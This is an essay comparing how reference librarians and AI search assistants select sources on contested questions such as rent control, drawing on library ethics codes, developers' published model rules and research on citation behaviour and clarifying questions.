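# What reference librarianship teaches about source selection by AI assistants

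## Reference librarians, AI assistants and contested questions

A reference librarian answers people's questions and guides them to sources. According to the encyclopedia article *Reference Services and Information Access*, a government report of 1893 counted "personal assistance" among the five main practices of a library, alongside book selection, classification, cataloguing and the planning of the building. AI assistants, which are chat systems built on language models, now do part of the same work. Someone types a question, and the assistant searches the web and writes an answer with a few links. Both the librarian and the assistant select sources, which means they decide which documents to consult and which to show the person.

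Source selection matters a great deal on contested questions, those on which informed people or large groups publicly disagree, and little when all competent sources agree. For example, someone who asks whether rent control (laws that limit what landlords may charge or how fast they may raise rents) is a good policy will probably come away with a different view after reading a tenants' union pamphlet than after reading an economics journal.

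### What a reference librarian does

The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), the branch of the American Library Association responsible for reference work, defines reference as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need" (*Definition of Reference*, 2021). The need must be current, so a workshop that staff prepare in advance does not count. Directing someone to the printers does not count either. RUSA's *Reference Services*, a guide to what belongs in a library's statistics, limits the term to contacts in which a staff member uses, recommends or interprets sources, or teaches someone to use them.

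Suppose a man asks a public librarian, "Is rent control a good policy?" The librarian first finds out what he wants to know, in a conversation called the reference interview. Say he has to vote on a local measure and wants to know how such laws have worked elsewhere. She then chooses where to look: the catalogue for books, a database of economics journals for studies, a newspaper archive for the local debate. She may turn the screen towards him and explain the search terms as she tries them. She gives him a few results that she judges reliable, perhaps a review of the research, a book by a defender of rent control and a report from a housing agency. If the library has nothing on his own city, she sends him to the city's housing office. Before leaving, she tells him that he can ask for more help, as *Reference Librarianship*, a textbook chapter, advises. RUSA's list of examples of reference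 work includes nearly all of these steps.

The man then does the reading himself. Some libraries make a principle of this. At LCC, an American college, reference librarians "instruct, guide, and coach rather than just provide answers", and they do not do research for the faculty either. A public library may be more willing to answer a simple question directly, but even there, someone who asks about rent control usually leaves with a few documents.

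Those documents were on hand because somebody had chosen them earlier. A library's collection is everything it has chosen to hold or give access to. Staff build it over years for a whole community, before any particular person asks anything, whereas reference serves one person with one question now. The report of 1893 listed the two jobs separately, and RUSA's *Documents by Topic*, its index of professional guidelines, still does. The jobs overlap somewhat, since RUSA's definition of reference also mentions collecting and managing resources, and in a small library the same person may do both. But they make different demands, because a library can buy books both for and against rent control, while the librarian at the desk has to decide which of them to pick up.

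A reader can therefore miss a source because the library never acquired it or because the librarian left it on the shelf. The man can fairly easily find what the librarian left out, since he can search the catalogue himself and look at the books shelved next to the one she gave him.

### How an assistant gets from a question to its citations

Now the same man types the same question into an assistant, which must first decide whether to search. Anthropic explains in *Web search tool*, a page in its Claude Platform Docs, that its assistant Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. A question about rent control involves both, because the textbook treatment is decades old and cities keep passing new measures. If the assistant does not search, it answers from what the model learned in training, without consulting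 any web pages, and the man cannot trace what he reads to a source.

This was common in early search assistants. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, all from models with search switched on. Google's Gemini models fetched nothing in 34% of their answers and OpenAI's GPT-4o models in 24%. Those models are no longer current, but the problem persists. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked three assistants 651 questions about home internet service every day for 90 days, and ChatGPT gave no citation in 31% of its answers. They used small models (GPT-5.4 nano in ChatGPT's case), reached them through the developers' interfaces and asked commercial questions, so their percentages may not carry over to housing policy. Their study is still the closest look at the steps that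 follow.

When the assistant does search, it rewrites the man's question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the system typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries, looks at the first results and may then send more specific queries. It may also use the user's approximate location and facts it has saved about him. Google's AI Mode also runs several background searches for a single question, according to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*. In Chen and Koudas's tests, ChatGPT wrote about four queries per question and kept only 43% of the question's words. A query about rent control and housing supply will bring up different literature from one about rent control and displacement. If the assistant writes only one of these queries, the man misses the sources that match only the other, and he never learns that the other was possible.

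The next step is retrieval, and a search can return only what its index contains. OpenAI tells website owners to let its crawler (the program that collects pages) visit their sites if they want to be eligible to appear in search results. Anthropic lets any company that builds a product on Claude list the websites that searches must never return, or the only ones they may return. The company can also cap the number of searches. Users of that product have no obvious way to learn that such a list exists. They also cannot reproduce the results by searching for themselves. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

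The system then ranks the pages it has retrieved, and it rarely cites those with low ranks. ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10, and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Why some pages rank higher than others is mostly unknown. OpenAI says only that ranking uses "multiple factors", and Chen and Koudas found that similarity between page and query explained little of the order they observed.

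An ordinary web search would end here, with the ranked list on the user's screen. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) points out that in AI search the list goes to the model. More selection follows. Recent versions of Claude's search tool let the model write a short program that filters the results for relevance before they reach the text used to write the answer. The order of the remaining results can also affect which ones the answer cites. Chen and Koudas gave two models the same eight sources in eight different orders. The model behind ChatGPT cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect, so this is a defect of particular systems that developers can presumably remove.

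In the last step, the assistant writes the answer and links to sources. It may ignore a page it has retrieved, or draw heavily on one without linking to it. In the 2025 data, Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. An outsider often cannot tell whether the uncited pages influenced the answer. GPT-4o's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, and Strauss and colleagues suspect this was because OpenAI had trimmed the logs to the cited pages. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) describes source selection and the display of citations as "often black-box platform decisions". ChatGPT now has a Sources button, which helps somewhat by listing other relevant links beside the cited ones where available.

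A model's memory also affects answers that rest on a search. In Chen and Koudas's study, for 46% of ChatGPT's unprompted brand mentions, no cited page named the brand. Memory shaped the searches too. The model included a brand in its queries 67% of the time if it would have recommended that brand without searching, and 11% of the time otherwise. Similarly, in an answer about rent control, a model might write from memory that most economists oppose it, in a paragraph whose only link leads to a news story about a vote. A reader who saw the link would have no reason to suspect that the claim about economists was unsourced.

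### Settled, open and value questions

Librarians and AI assistants will mishandle some disagreements if they treat them all alike. A question of fact is settled when the evidence is conclusive and open when experts still dispute the answer. A question of value depends on what people think is good or fair, so evidence alone cannot answer it. How loudly people argue is a poor guide to which kind of question it is. For example, the human causes of climate change are settled, even though large groups of people reject them.

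"Is rent control a good policy?" runs together a question of fact and a question of value. The factual part is what rent control does to rents and to the supply of housing. Here there is a lot of research. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, a journal review, concluded that controls are quite effective at slowing the growth of the rents they cover and have a wide range of adverse effects elsewhere. Kholodilin's *Rent Control* (2024), a summary for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, gives the counts:

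| Outcome | Studies | Found a fall | Found no effect | Found a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents of controlled homes | 65 | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply of housing | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| New construction | 16 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Rents of uncontrolled homes | 17 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Home ownership | 22 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

A count like this treats weak and strong studies equally and combines results from quite different laws. Still, the finding in the first row is about as settled as any in the field. Economists also largely agree about supply. The Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* reports a 2024 poll of American economists about a proposal to cap yearly rent rises at 5% for landlords with more than 50 units. Weighted by confidence, 72% expected it to substantially reduce the number of apartments for rent, and 7% disagreed. The Clark Center calls opinion "mostly settled".

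Part of the factual question is still open, because it is unclear how much the effects of rent control depend on the design of the law. Two studies of New Jersey towns found that rent control had little effect on new building. *Economists Are Right To Hate Rent Control*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, responds that these towns generally exempted new buildings, so developers had little reason to hold back. This is a fair objection, but if it is right, a law with such an exemption may do less harm to construction than the general verdict suggests.

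The value part is whose interests count, and how much. The economist Aaron Edlin, answering a Clark Center poll, expected rent control to benefit sitting tenants but leave fewer affordable apartments for people looking for one. Brookings, a research institution in Washington, similarly says that rent control helps current tenants in the short run but makes housing less affordable in the long run. Two people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about the policy, if one thinks that people should be able to stay in the homes they have and the other thinks first of the young family moving to the city. Kholodilin makes the same point about home ownership, saying that whether a rise is welcome is a matter of "political value judgements rather than economics".

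Sources often shift from one part of the question to the other. Fortune (2025) wrote that economists "universally, hate rent control" and cited a 2012 poll in which 2% agreed that it had done good. But the poll statement, which the Clark Center still displays, concerned only the effect of local rent limits on the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. One panelist, Pinelopi Goldberg, commented that price controls discourage supply, but added that without rent control nobody outside the top 1% would be left in Manhattan. Someone who read only Fortune's sentence would not guess that an economist could hold both views.

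The dispute is also ongoing, so an assistant that answers without looking anything up may miss recent developments. In June 2026 New York City's Rent Guidelines Board, which sets the permitted increases for the city's rent-stabilized apartments, approved a freeze. Nitzberg's *Mamdani celebrates rent freeze for stabilized housing as board member quits* (2026) reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated the decision, while a board member resigned and attacked how the vote was run. Ten days earlier, City Limits' opinion piece *The Economic Case for a Rent Freeze* (2026) had argued that even four years without increases would not substantially disrupt the housing stock.

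### Where the two jobs differ

By 1995, newspapers were describing early search engines such as Yahoo! and Lycos as computerized librarians. In one respect the comparison suited them better than it suits today's AI assistants, because a search engine, like a librarian, gave people documents and left the reading to them. An assistant writes the answer, so it decides what to say about the sources as well as which ones to use, and the person may never open any of them.

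A library also has room for dozens of books on housing policy, so readers with opposite views can each find their own. In Chen and Koudas's daily collection, ChatGPT's answers cited 2 pages on average and Gemini's cited 10, so an assistant has to decide in a few lines how to represent views that a library can shelve side by side. Assistants do have an advantage in speed, since few librarians could look through 26 pages while the man waits at the desk. Librarians also work under written professional codes, while developers write the rules for their own assistants.

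An AI assistant's bias in selecting sources can also affect far more people than a librarian's. A librarian with a blind spot affects the people who come to one desk, and a colleague at the next branch may not share it, whereas one assistant serves millions. Those users do not all see the same pages. When Chen and Koudas put a question to ChatGPT twice on the same day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15%. But the same ranking system is used for all of those answers, so if it favours one kind of source, the bias will affect a great many answers while being hard to see in any single one.

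## What library codes and AI developers' rules require

American librarians have had a written statement of principle on disputed subjects since 1939, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. These texts are not laws, and they don't settle which three documents someone should read about rent control, but they rule out some ways of choosing them.

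### The library codes

The American Library Association (ALA) is the main professional body for librarians in the United States. Two of the seven articles in ALA's *Library Bill of Rights* (1939) bear on source selection. Under Article I, libraries provide resources for everyone in the community they serve and should not exclude a work because of its creators' origin, background or views. Under Article II, they should offer material covering "all points of view" on current and historical issues, and should not remove any of it because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval".

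A library that follows both articles would want the tenants' union pamphlet as well as the economics journal, and it could not turn down a landlords' association report just because landlords wrote it. ALA reads Article II very broadly. Its *Interpretations of the Library Bill of Rights*, a set of policy documents adopted by its governing council, places no qualifiers for viewpoint, origin or politics on "all points of view". No library can provide every point of view, since shelf space and money are limited. Article II also covers what a library provides as a whole, so it is of limited help to a librarian choosing three documents to give someone.

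ALA's Code of Ethics is closer to her situation. In the 2008 version, which appears in ALA's *Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies*, librarians promise "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests" (principle 1). They also promise to keep their personal convictions separate from their professional duties, and not to let their beliefs interfere with access to the library's resources (principle 7). A librarian who lets out a flat and thinks rent control is theft can keep that view, but she still has to fetch the book that defends rent control. Principle 7 does not cover whether she should give her own opinion if the man asks for it.

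The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) published a code for librarians worldwide in August 2012. IFLA (2012) describes the job as supporting the recording of information and providing access to it. It adds that librarians have a social responsibility because information services exist for people's social, cultural and economic well-being. The code is looser than ALA's. The announcement, IFLA's *Just released* (2012), describes it as "a series of ethical propositions", and the preamble includes the sentence "Full compliance with this code is not expected."

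### How ALA dropped its accuracy test

Article II of ALA's *Library Bill of Rights* does not require a book to be accurate, though an earlier version came close. Under that version, libraries were to offer the fullest practicable range of material on all sides of an issue, but only works "of sound factual authority" were protected from removal for partisan or doctrinal reasons. A library could therefore remove a book because of its politics without breaking the rule, as long as someone judged its facts unsound.

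The usual date for the change, 1967, is right. An archive record of ALA's *Library Bill of Rights* (1967) dates the revised text to June 27 of that year, which agrees with the list of amendments printed with the current version. According to Newsletter on Intellectual Freedom's *Index* (1967), the March issue of this ALA newsletter on censorship explained the proposal and the November issue reported its approval.

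The reason usually given is that a librarian had used the phrase to keep out a religious work. *The Library Bill of Rights in the 1960s* (Samek, 1996) says that a Catholic librarian in Belleville, Illinois, excluded a Protestant document because it lacked "sound factual authority". Samek took the story from a manual that ALA published in 1992, 25 years after the event. The 1967 index partly supports it, with an entry for the March issue about an Illinois librarian who cited the Library Bill of Rights as the reason for excluding a book. The entry doesn't mention Belleville or religion, so those details come from the later account, but ALA evidently knew of the case when it proposed the revision. ALA also had other reasons for the revision, including a complaint in the same issue that the Bill misdescribed cooperation with groups that resist limits on free expression.

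The phrase was easy to misuse because the Bill did not say what counted as sound factual authority or who should judge it. Ervin Gaines, who chaired ALA's Intellectual Freedom Committee in 1967, later wrote that librarians could use the old version as a "shield for their prejudices". But the Belleville librarian may have acted in good faith, since a Protestant tract might well have looked factually unsound to a devout Catholic. People who disagree about a doctrine usually disagree about the facts behind it too, so when a library tests for factual soundness, whichever side runs the library decides what passes.

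Some people thought that ALA had given up something useful by deleting the standard. Baldwin, who wrote about the Library Bill of Rights from a legal perspective, asked, "Doesn't this standard have some value?" He also doubted that the new text would prevent biased choices, because a librarian can always pass off a political decision as a practical one by saying that a book does not match the community's needs. Samek replied by asking whether factual error and political bias are always easy to tell apart.

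They are easier to tell apart on some subjects than on others. If a pamphlet claims that no study has found that rent control reduces construction, anyone can look up the studies and see that the claim is false. No one could check a Protestant account of salvation that way. The Belleville case is therefore good evidence against letting one person apply an undefined accuracy test, but weaker evidence against accuracy tests in general.

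ALA no longer makes accuracy a condition for including a book in a library's collection, but it still expects librarians to answer questions accurately. This division is sensible because readers can still find a book that a librarian passes over when answering a question, but they may never learn that an excluded book exists, and so can't judge whether excluding it was fair.

The pages that an AI assistant's search can return are its closest equivalent to a library's shelves, and its answer is the closest equivalent to the reference desk. A developer that blocks a tenants' union website as unreliable takes the same risk that ALA took before 1967. If the assistant instead retrieves the union's page, links to it and says that a figure is wrong, the reader can check that judgment. The parallel is imperfect because readers can't browse an assistant's index, so a page that the assistant retrieves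 but ignores is about as hard for them to find as one that the developer has blocked.

### Two readings of "all points of view"

Librarians soon disagreed about what the revised article required of them. From 1968, activists within ALA wanted the association to take positions on race, war and inequality. David Berninghausen, who directed Minnesota's library school, attacked them in a 1972 article, arguing that librarians should stay neutral on matters outside librarianship. Berninghausen drew fierce replies, including one from E. J. Josey, a black librarian raised in the South, who wrote that he had experienced "this kind of intellectual freedom" and rejected it.

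According to Samek, both sides liked the 1967 wording. Berninghausen took it as a statement of neutrality, while the activists thought that if a balanced collection was the ideal, librarians had a duty to correct unbalanced ones.

The same disagreement could arise over a list of sources on rent control. If most of the published research comes from economists, one librarian would consider it neutral to give the man a list made up mostly of economists, since that reflects the literature. Another would think the literature itself is lopsided, because tenants rarely publish in journals, and would deliberately look for their accounts. Each could cite Article II. If a developer told its model to "include all points of view", the model's lists could follow either approach without anyone having chosen it.

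### Who enforces the codes

ALA does not punish librarians who ignore its codes. In a Q&A on the Code of Ethics, it explains that it is a voluntary organization and does not license anyone. It could expel or censure a member, but US antitrust law would require good cause or a fair procedure with a hearing, legal representation and an appeal, and ALA does not have the resources for such a procedure.

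ALA once tried to enforce the Library Bill of Rights. A programme set up in 1969 investigated three complaints, and ALA replaced it with new committees in 1971 and 1990. The last committee ran out of money in September 1992, and ALA has not tried since. None of these committees explicitly covered the Code of Ethics.

The codes become binding, to the extent that they ever do, when a library adopts them as its own policy, which ALA encourages. The library is then responsible for enforcing them. So if the man believes the librarian hid the case for rent control from him, he can complain to her director or the library's board, but there is no point in writing to ALA. ALA also expects every library to have a written procedure for reviewing complaints from people who want a book removed.

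### ALA's guidance on AI

ALA's council adopted *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* in Chicago on June 28, 2026. The vote was 114 to 0, with three abstentions, according to American Libraries' *Council II* (2026). Some members wanted future versions to deal with copyright, and others wanted more attention to school librarians. The council told its technology committee to revisit the document in light of these concerns. *ALA Liaison Report July 2026* (Scagnelli-Townley, 2026) notes that the committee must report back by the winter 2027 council meeting.

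A working group of 30 people, ranging from strong opponents of AI to strong supporters, wrote ALA's AI guidance. Perhaps for that reason, the guidance takes no position on whether libraries should adopt AI. In American Libraries' *How ALA’s AI Guidance Came Together* (2026), co-chair Chip McAuley described its message as "Here's what to consider", not "Here's what you do".

ALA's most relevant recommendation for source selection covers search tools that use AI to rank or recommend material. ALA wants libraries to check whether these tools misrepresent certain viewpoints, authors, subjects, languages or communities, or make them harder to find. Libraries should do this when they install a tool, after any major change to it, and on a regular schedule. If the vendor limits what they can inspect, they should record that and use what they can see, such as the tool's results and complaints from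 users. They should also keep ordinary ways of searching, such as browsing by subject, so that readers can bypass the ranking.

Article II of the Library Bill of Rights was written with the removal of materials in mind. ALA now goes well beyond that by treating low ranking as a threat too. A tool can leave every book in the catalogue and still put one side of a debate on page six of the results, where few people will look.

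However, the recommendation does not specify what normal visibility would be. Suppose a librarian searches for "rent control" in a new AI tool and finds that eight of the first ten results are critical of the policy. The tool may be biased, or it may be reflecting the research, most of which finds adverse effects on supply. To tell which, she would need some idea of how prominent each view should be. She could at least run the same search in the old catalogue and look into large differences, though the old catalogue is not a neutral standard either.

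The guidance is also written for libraries and covers the tools they choose and use. Under it, librarians should help people compare AI output with trusted sources. That helps the man if he comes to the desk, but if he asks ChatGPT at home, only the developer's rules apply.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the latest version, dated October 29, 2026, groups the guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. It describes supporting human agency as strengthening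 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and says that care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

All three bear on the rent control question but are too general to decide it. An assistant could write only true sentences and still cite only landlords' groups. The value of human agency arguably counts against that, since a person who has seen only one side is in a worse position to choose. The phrase about professional norms might even make the librarians' codes apply, because an assistant that picks sources is doing part of a librarian's job, but a single phrase is weak support for that reading.

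OpenAI has been more specific about requests. Its study comparing its Model Spec with public opinion cites a statement from the Spec that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Under this rule, the assistant should write the best case for or against rent control, whichever the user requests. But the man in the library asked a neutral question, and a rule about one-sided requests does not settle how many sides the assistant should show him. OpenAI acknowledged that people could interpret the statement in many ways. In the study, a model that ranked answers according to the Spec agreed with members of the public about 80% of the time, but that average covered the rules in general, so it gives little assurance about the most divisive questions.

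OpenAI also appeals to intellectual freedom, the principle behind the Library Bill of Rights. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". ALA had a similar worry about librarians who decide which doctrines are sound. But ALA wants readers to be able to find every view, including ones they did not ask for, whereas OpenAI's argument is about following instructions. An assistant meets OpenAI's standard if it finds only studies that support a user's opinion because he told it to.

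The Model Spec also lets companies that build products on OpenAI's models direct their own applications within limits OpenAI sets, and users direct the model within both sets of limits. ALA's Code has no such party between the profession and the reader, and principle 6 forbids librarians to advance private interests at users' expense. The OpenAI (2025) version of the Spec listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. That is understandable for a business, but on a contested question the source least likely to embarrass the company may not be the most informative one.

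It is unclear how much the 2026 revision changes in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar philosophically and practically. His main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. Choosing sources on a contested question is often a hard case.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by contrast, mostly describes factors and priorities for the model to weigh, though it also includes some things that Claude should never do. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself". This resembles ALA's view of its Code, whose broad statements "cannot and do not dictate conduct to cover particular situations". Librarians, however, interpret those statements with years of training and advice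 from colleagues, who can also ask them to explain a choice. Anyone can check whether an assistant has broken a rule such as "link to every study you mention", but it is much harder for an outsider to show that it has weighed its priorities badly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that what the constitution means for the average user is unclear for now.

### The clauses side by side

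The table compares ALA's texts with OpenAI's. It leaves out Anthropic's constitution, which consists mostly of priorities to weigh and so does not divide neatly into clauses. The OpenAI column draws on the 2026 values and the company's earlier statements.

| | ALA | OpenAI | What these clauses leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Librarians give accurate answers, but books need not pass an accuracy test | Models are truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about | How reliable a source must be before anyone recommends it |
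| Range of views | Libraries provide all points of view | Models generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum | How many views belong in a short answer to a neutral question |
| Own opinions | Personal beliefs do not interfere with access to resources | The company's view of the social good does not decide which instructions models obey | What to do when someone asks for an opinion |
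| Sources | Libraries do not exclude works because of their creators' views, and they review AI ranking | Models follow relevant professional norms | Which sources come first, and which claims need one |
| Complaints | Libraries that adopt the codes enforce them, and ALA does not | The company invites feedback on its rules | Who decides whether an answer unfairly left a source out |

The man is worst off in the last row if he used an assistant. A library director has a name and an office, and can walk over to the shelf with him. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI promised to invite community feedback, and it released the text and a set of test prompts for anyone to reuse. This helps researchers check the models against the rules, but it does not give the man a ruling on the answer he received.

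Technology companies can set up something stronger. Users can appeal Meta's content enforcement decisions to its Oversight Board, whose rulings act as precedents. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the board as institutionally independent. But users appeal decisions they know about, such as the removal of a post. The man would first have to find out that his assistant had retrieved a defence of rent control and left it out.

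## Finding out what the person is asking

A librarian can't apply any of these rules until she knows what the person wants to find out, and people's first questions are often a poor guide to that. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, mentions someone who asked whether a place with a certain name existed and turned out to need information on rat repellents. Librarians use the reference interview to find out what the person needs. AI assistants have the same problem, but they usually start searching straight away.

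### Taylor's four levels and five filters

Robert Taylor, who directed the library at Hampshire College, described four levels of need behind a question. The table lists them, with a guess at how each might look for the man who has to vote on rent control.

| Level | What it is | The voter's version |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A vague dissatisfaction, probably impossible to put into words | He feels uneasy about the measure on the ballot |
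| Conscious need | An ill-defined description in the person's own mind | Would a cap help people like him or make things worse? |
| Formalized need | A rational statement of the question in concrete terms | What happened to rents and new building in cities that capped rents? |
| Compromised need | The question recast to suit what the library's files can deliver | "Evidence that rent control fails" |

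The last level is "compromised" because the person has guessed what the system can handle and trimmed the question to fit. Taylor thought the librarian should work back from that question to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious one, before planning a search. He contrasted this with treating the question as a command, which assumes the person already knows which item will meet the need.

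To work out what the person is asking, the librarian finds out five things, which Taylor called filters: the subject, the person's purpose, the person's background, how the question fits the way the library organizes its material, and what kind of answer the person will accept. With the voter, she might find out whether he means a fixed ceiling on rents or a limit on yearly increases, and whether he has read any economics. She would check which terms the catalogue uses for such laws. He may want a two-page summary rather than a journal article. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical of the five, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it.

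Taylor based the five filters on taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists. The four levels did not come from these interviews, although people often cite them as if they did. In *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, Pikas (2007) points out that the levels appear in Taylor's earlier work, where he credited them partly to another author. Pikas also complains that Taylor did not explain how he chose the librarians or analysed what they told him. The levels are not a research finding, but they are still a useful way to think about a question, and Pikas wants Taylor's paper to be mandatory reading in library schools.

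Taylor also left out public librarians on purpose. He wanted people who had to negotiate questions in depth, so he went to specialist libraries with highly motivated users, many of them engineers. Those users tended to open with questions that were too specific. Nordlie, a Norwegian library researcher, compared opening queries in online search logs with the opening questions people put to librarians, and found both too general. Both results can be true, since the users were different, and either way a librarian who takes the first wording literally will often search for the wrong thing. Nordlie also found that searches succeeded far more often when a librarian helped, though people who ask for help may be looking for different things than people who search alone.

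### Neutral questioning

A librarian who asks about someone's purpose can easily steer the answer. If she asks the voter, "Do you want the economics or the politics?", he has to pick one, even if he had never divided the subject that way. Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral Questioning*, proposed a technique meant to avoid this. The librarian asks open questions, but directs them at three things: the situation that led to the query, the gap in what the person understands, and the use the person expects to make of the information. Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, a Taiwanese review of the method, reprints their sample questions, including these:

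- Situation: "Tell me how this problem arose."
- Gap: "What would you like to know about X?"
- Use: "How are you planning to use this information?"

One such question may not be enough. In an exchange that Lin retells, a reader asked for material on earthquakes. The librarian asked how it would help, and the reader wanted to know whether China had ever had an earthquake. The librarian asked how knowing that would help, and learned that the reader had to write a report on a natural disaster in some country. A librarian who stopped after the first answer would have looked up Chinese earthquakes, although material on a flood in Bangladesh might have suited the reader just as well.

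Librarians did not usually ask open questions of this kind. Lin cites a 1978 analysis of 336 interviews at four public libraries, in which 90% of the librarians' questions were closed, meaning they called for a yes or no or a choice from a list. Some of the librarians Dervin and Dewdney trained objected that the technique was unnatural and slow, and they worried that readers would feel spied on. Lin therefore advises librarians to respond to the topic first, explain why they are asking, and put the question indirectly, for example by saying that they could find more suitable material if they knew what it was for.

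The evidence that neutral questioning works is mixed. Dewdney tested it with 24 librarians in three large public libraries, recording 332 interviews and surveying 236 users. Eight librarians learned neutral questioning, eight learned general communication skills and eight had no training. According to Lin, those who used neutral questioning gave more helpful information than the other groups. But they did not clearly improve on their own earlier results, so they may have been better librarians to begin with. The training did make them more inclined to ask open questions and less likely to misjudge a need too early.

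Dervin and Dewdney answered the complaint about time by arguing that a longer interview prevents wasted searches. That argument is good when a search takes a librarian half an hour, but weaker for an AI assistant, which can search, show the result and search again within a minute if the user objects. However, the user has to notice a problem with the first result, and the voter might not.

Patrick Wilson, another library scholar, took the opposite position in 1986. Under his "face value" rule, a librarian answers the question as stated and does not probe for motives. Lin interprets this partly as a challenge to librarians who interview only some people, since they may be mistaking prejudice for experience. This is a serious worry on contested questions, because a librarian who asks "Why do you need this?" only when she dislikes the request is judging it, even if she asks politely.

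### The RUSA guidelines and the Library Visit Study

RUSA sets out the profession's current expectations in its *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers* (2023), which a library blog reprints with a Chinese translation in *RUSA 參考與資訊服務提供者行為指南 2023年更新版* (2024). Staff should use "a system of open and closed questions" to identify what someone needs, then restate the question and ask whether they have it right. They should show "nonjudgmental interest" and avoid "expressing judgment, especially for controversial or sensitive topics".

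That clause covers only how staff treat the person and the request. Under the same guidelines, staff should also explain their choice of sources and search terms, and help people assess the accuracy, bias and coverage of what they find. A librarian can therefore tell the voter, without breaking the rule, that the articles in front of him all come from one side.

For the Library Visit Study at the University of Western Ontario, first-term library students went to a Canadian library of their choice and asked a question that interested them. Afterwards each wrote a step-by-step account of the visit and filled in a questionnaire. Nilsen (2004) reports on 261 visits to reference desks between 1991 and 2000. Staff conducted an interview in 49% of them. The researchers used a generous definition of an interview, which included asking a single question about the person's need, or repeating the key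 words of the request and pausing for more.

The main measure of success was whether the student would go back to the same staff member with another question. Overall, 65% said yes (75% at university libraries and 61% at public ones). Those who would not go back commonly described staff who had taken their first question at face value. They also described staff who sent them to a source without checking whether it helped, which happened in 37% of all visits. Willingness to return measures satisfaction, though, and a friendly librarian can give a wrong answer, so testing accuracy needs a different method.

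Online service did not obviously improve matters. In the first 42 visits by email or chat, in 2003, 62% of the students would have returned. Staff replied in 40 cases and interviewed the student in 8, all of them chats with university libraries. Nilsen describes the result as 20% of chats, but there were only 15 chats, so staff interviewed the student in about half of them, much as they did at the desk. Nilsen (2006), in *Comparing users' perspectives of in-person and virtual reference*, examined 85 online visits and found lower satisfaction than in person.

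These figures are more than twenty years old, and the students chose their own libraries and questions. Still, the librarians managed even a minimal interview only half the time, so it would be unfair to compare AI assistants with the textbook interview.

### When assistants ask questions

An AI assistant can also ask clarifying questions. The literature summary in *Let Me Clarify* (2026) cites evidence that one well-chosen question improves search results, but adds that "clarifying behavior remains scarce in practice". Models do seem able to help clarify a question when someone asks them to. Chiang and James, two librarians at the University of Calgary, recommend using tools such as ChatGPT during reference interviews to turn a student's vague topic into a focused question. Their article is an opinion column without data, but the use they describe is close to what Taylor wanted from librarians.

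Models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification, and a developer can't assume that a model which asks more will do better. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports an experiment in which models worked on office tasks and were free to ask questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, far more often than Claude. Its questions were also more specific, such as which of two quarters' figures to use, while Claude tended to ask broad ones about format. Yet GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions successfully and Claude 11%. These success rates are a poor guide to today's assistants, because both companies have since released stronger models and the tasks were much harder than finding sources.

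Work on programming tasks supports the same conclusion. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), success levelled off as the number of questions rose, partly because users couldn't answer a growing share of them. Librarians will recognize this problem from readers like the one Lin describes, who wants to learn about a composer but has to admit that he doesn't know whether the man was famous, where he came from or what kind of music he wrote. Some readers in that position blame themselves and give up.

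Training can make a model's questions much better. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removed details from requests and trained models to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When a model had to ask as many questions as there were missing details, training raised its score by about 50 points with a patient user. The gain largely disappeared when the model asked no questions. When the trained models could decide how much to ask, they stopped too soon and missed available information. Simulated users don't get bored or close the window as people do, so the gains with real users may be smaller.

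Clarifying questions take up the user's time, and they can also make the user trust the response too much. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people who got clarifying questions from the model were more satisfied, felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. When the response broke one of their requirements, they were more likely to leave the mistake in if one of the model's questions had been about that requirement.

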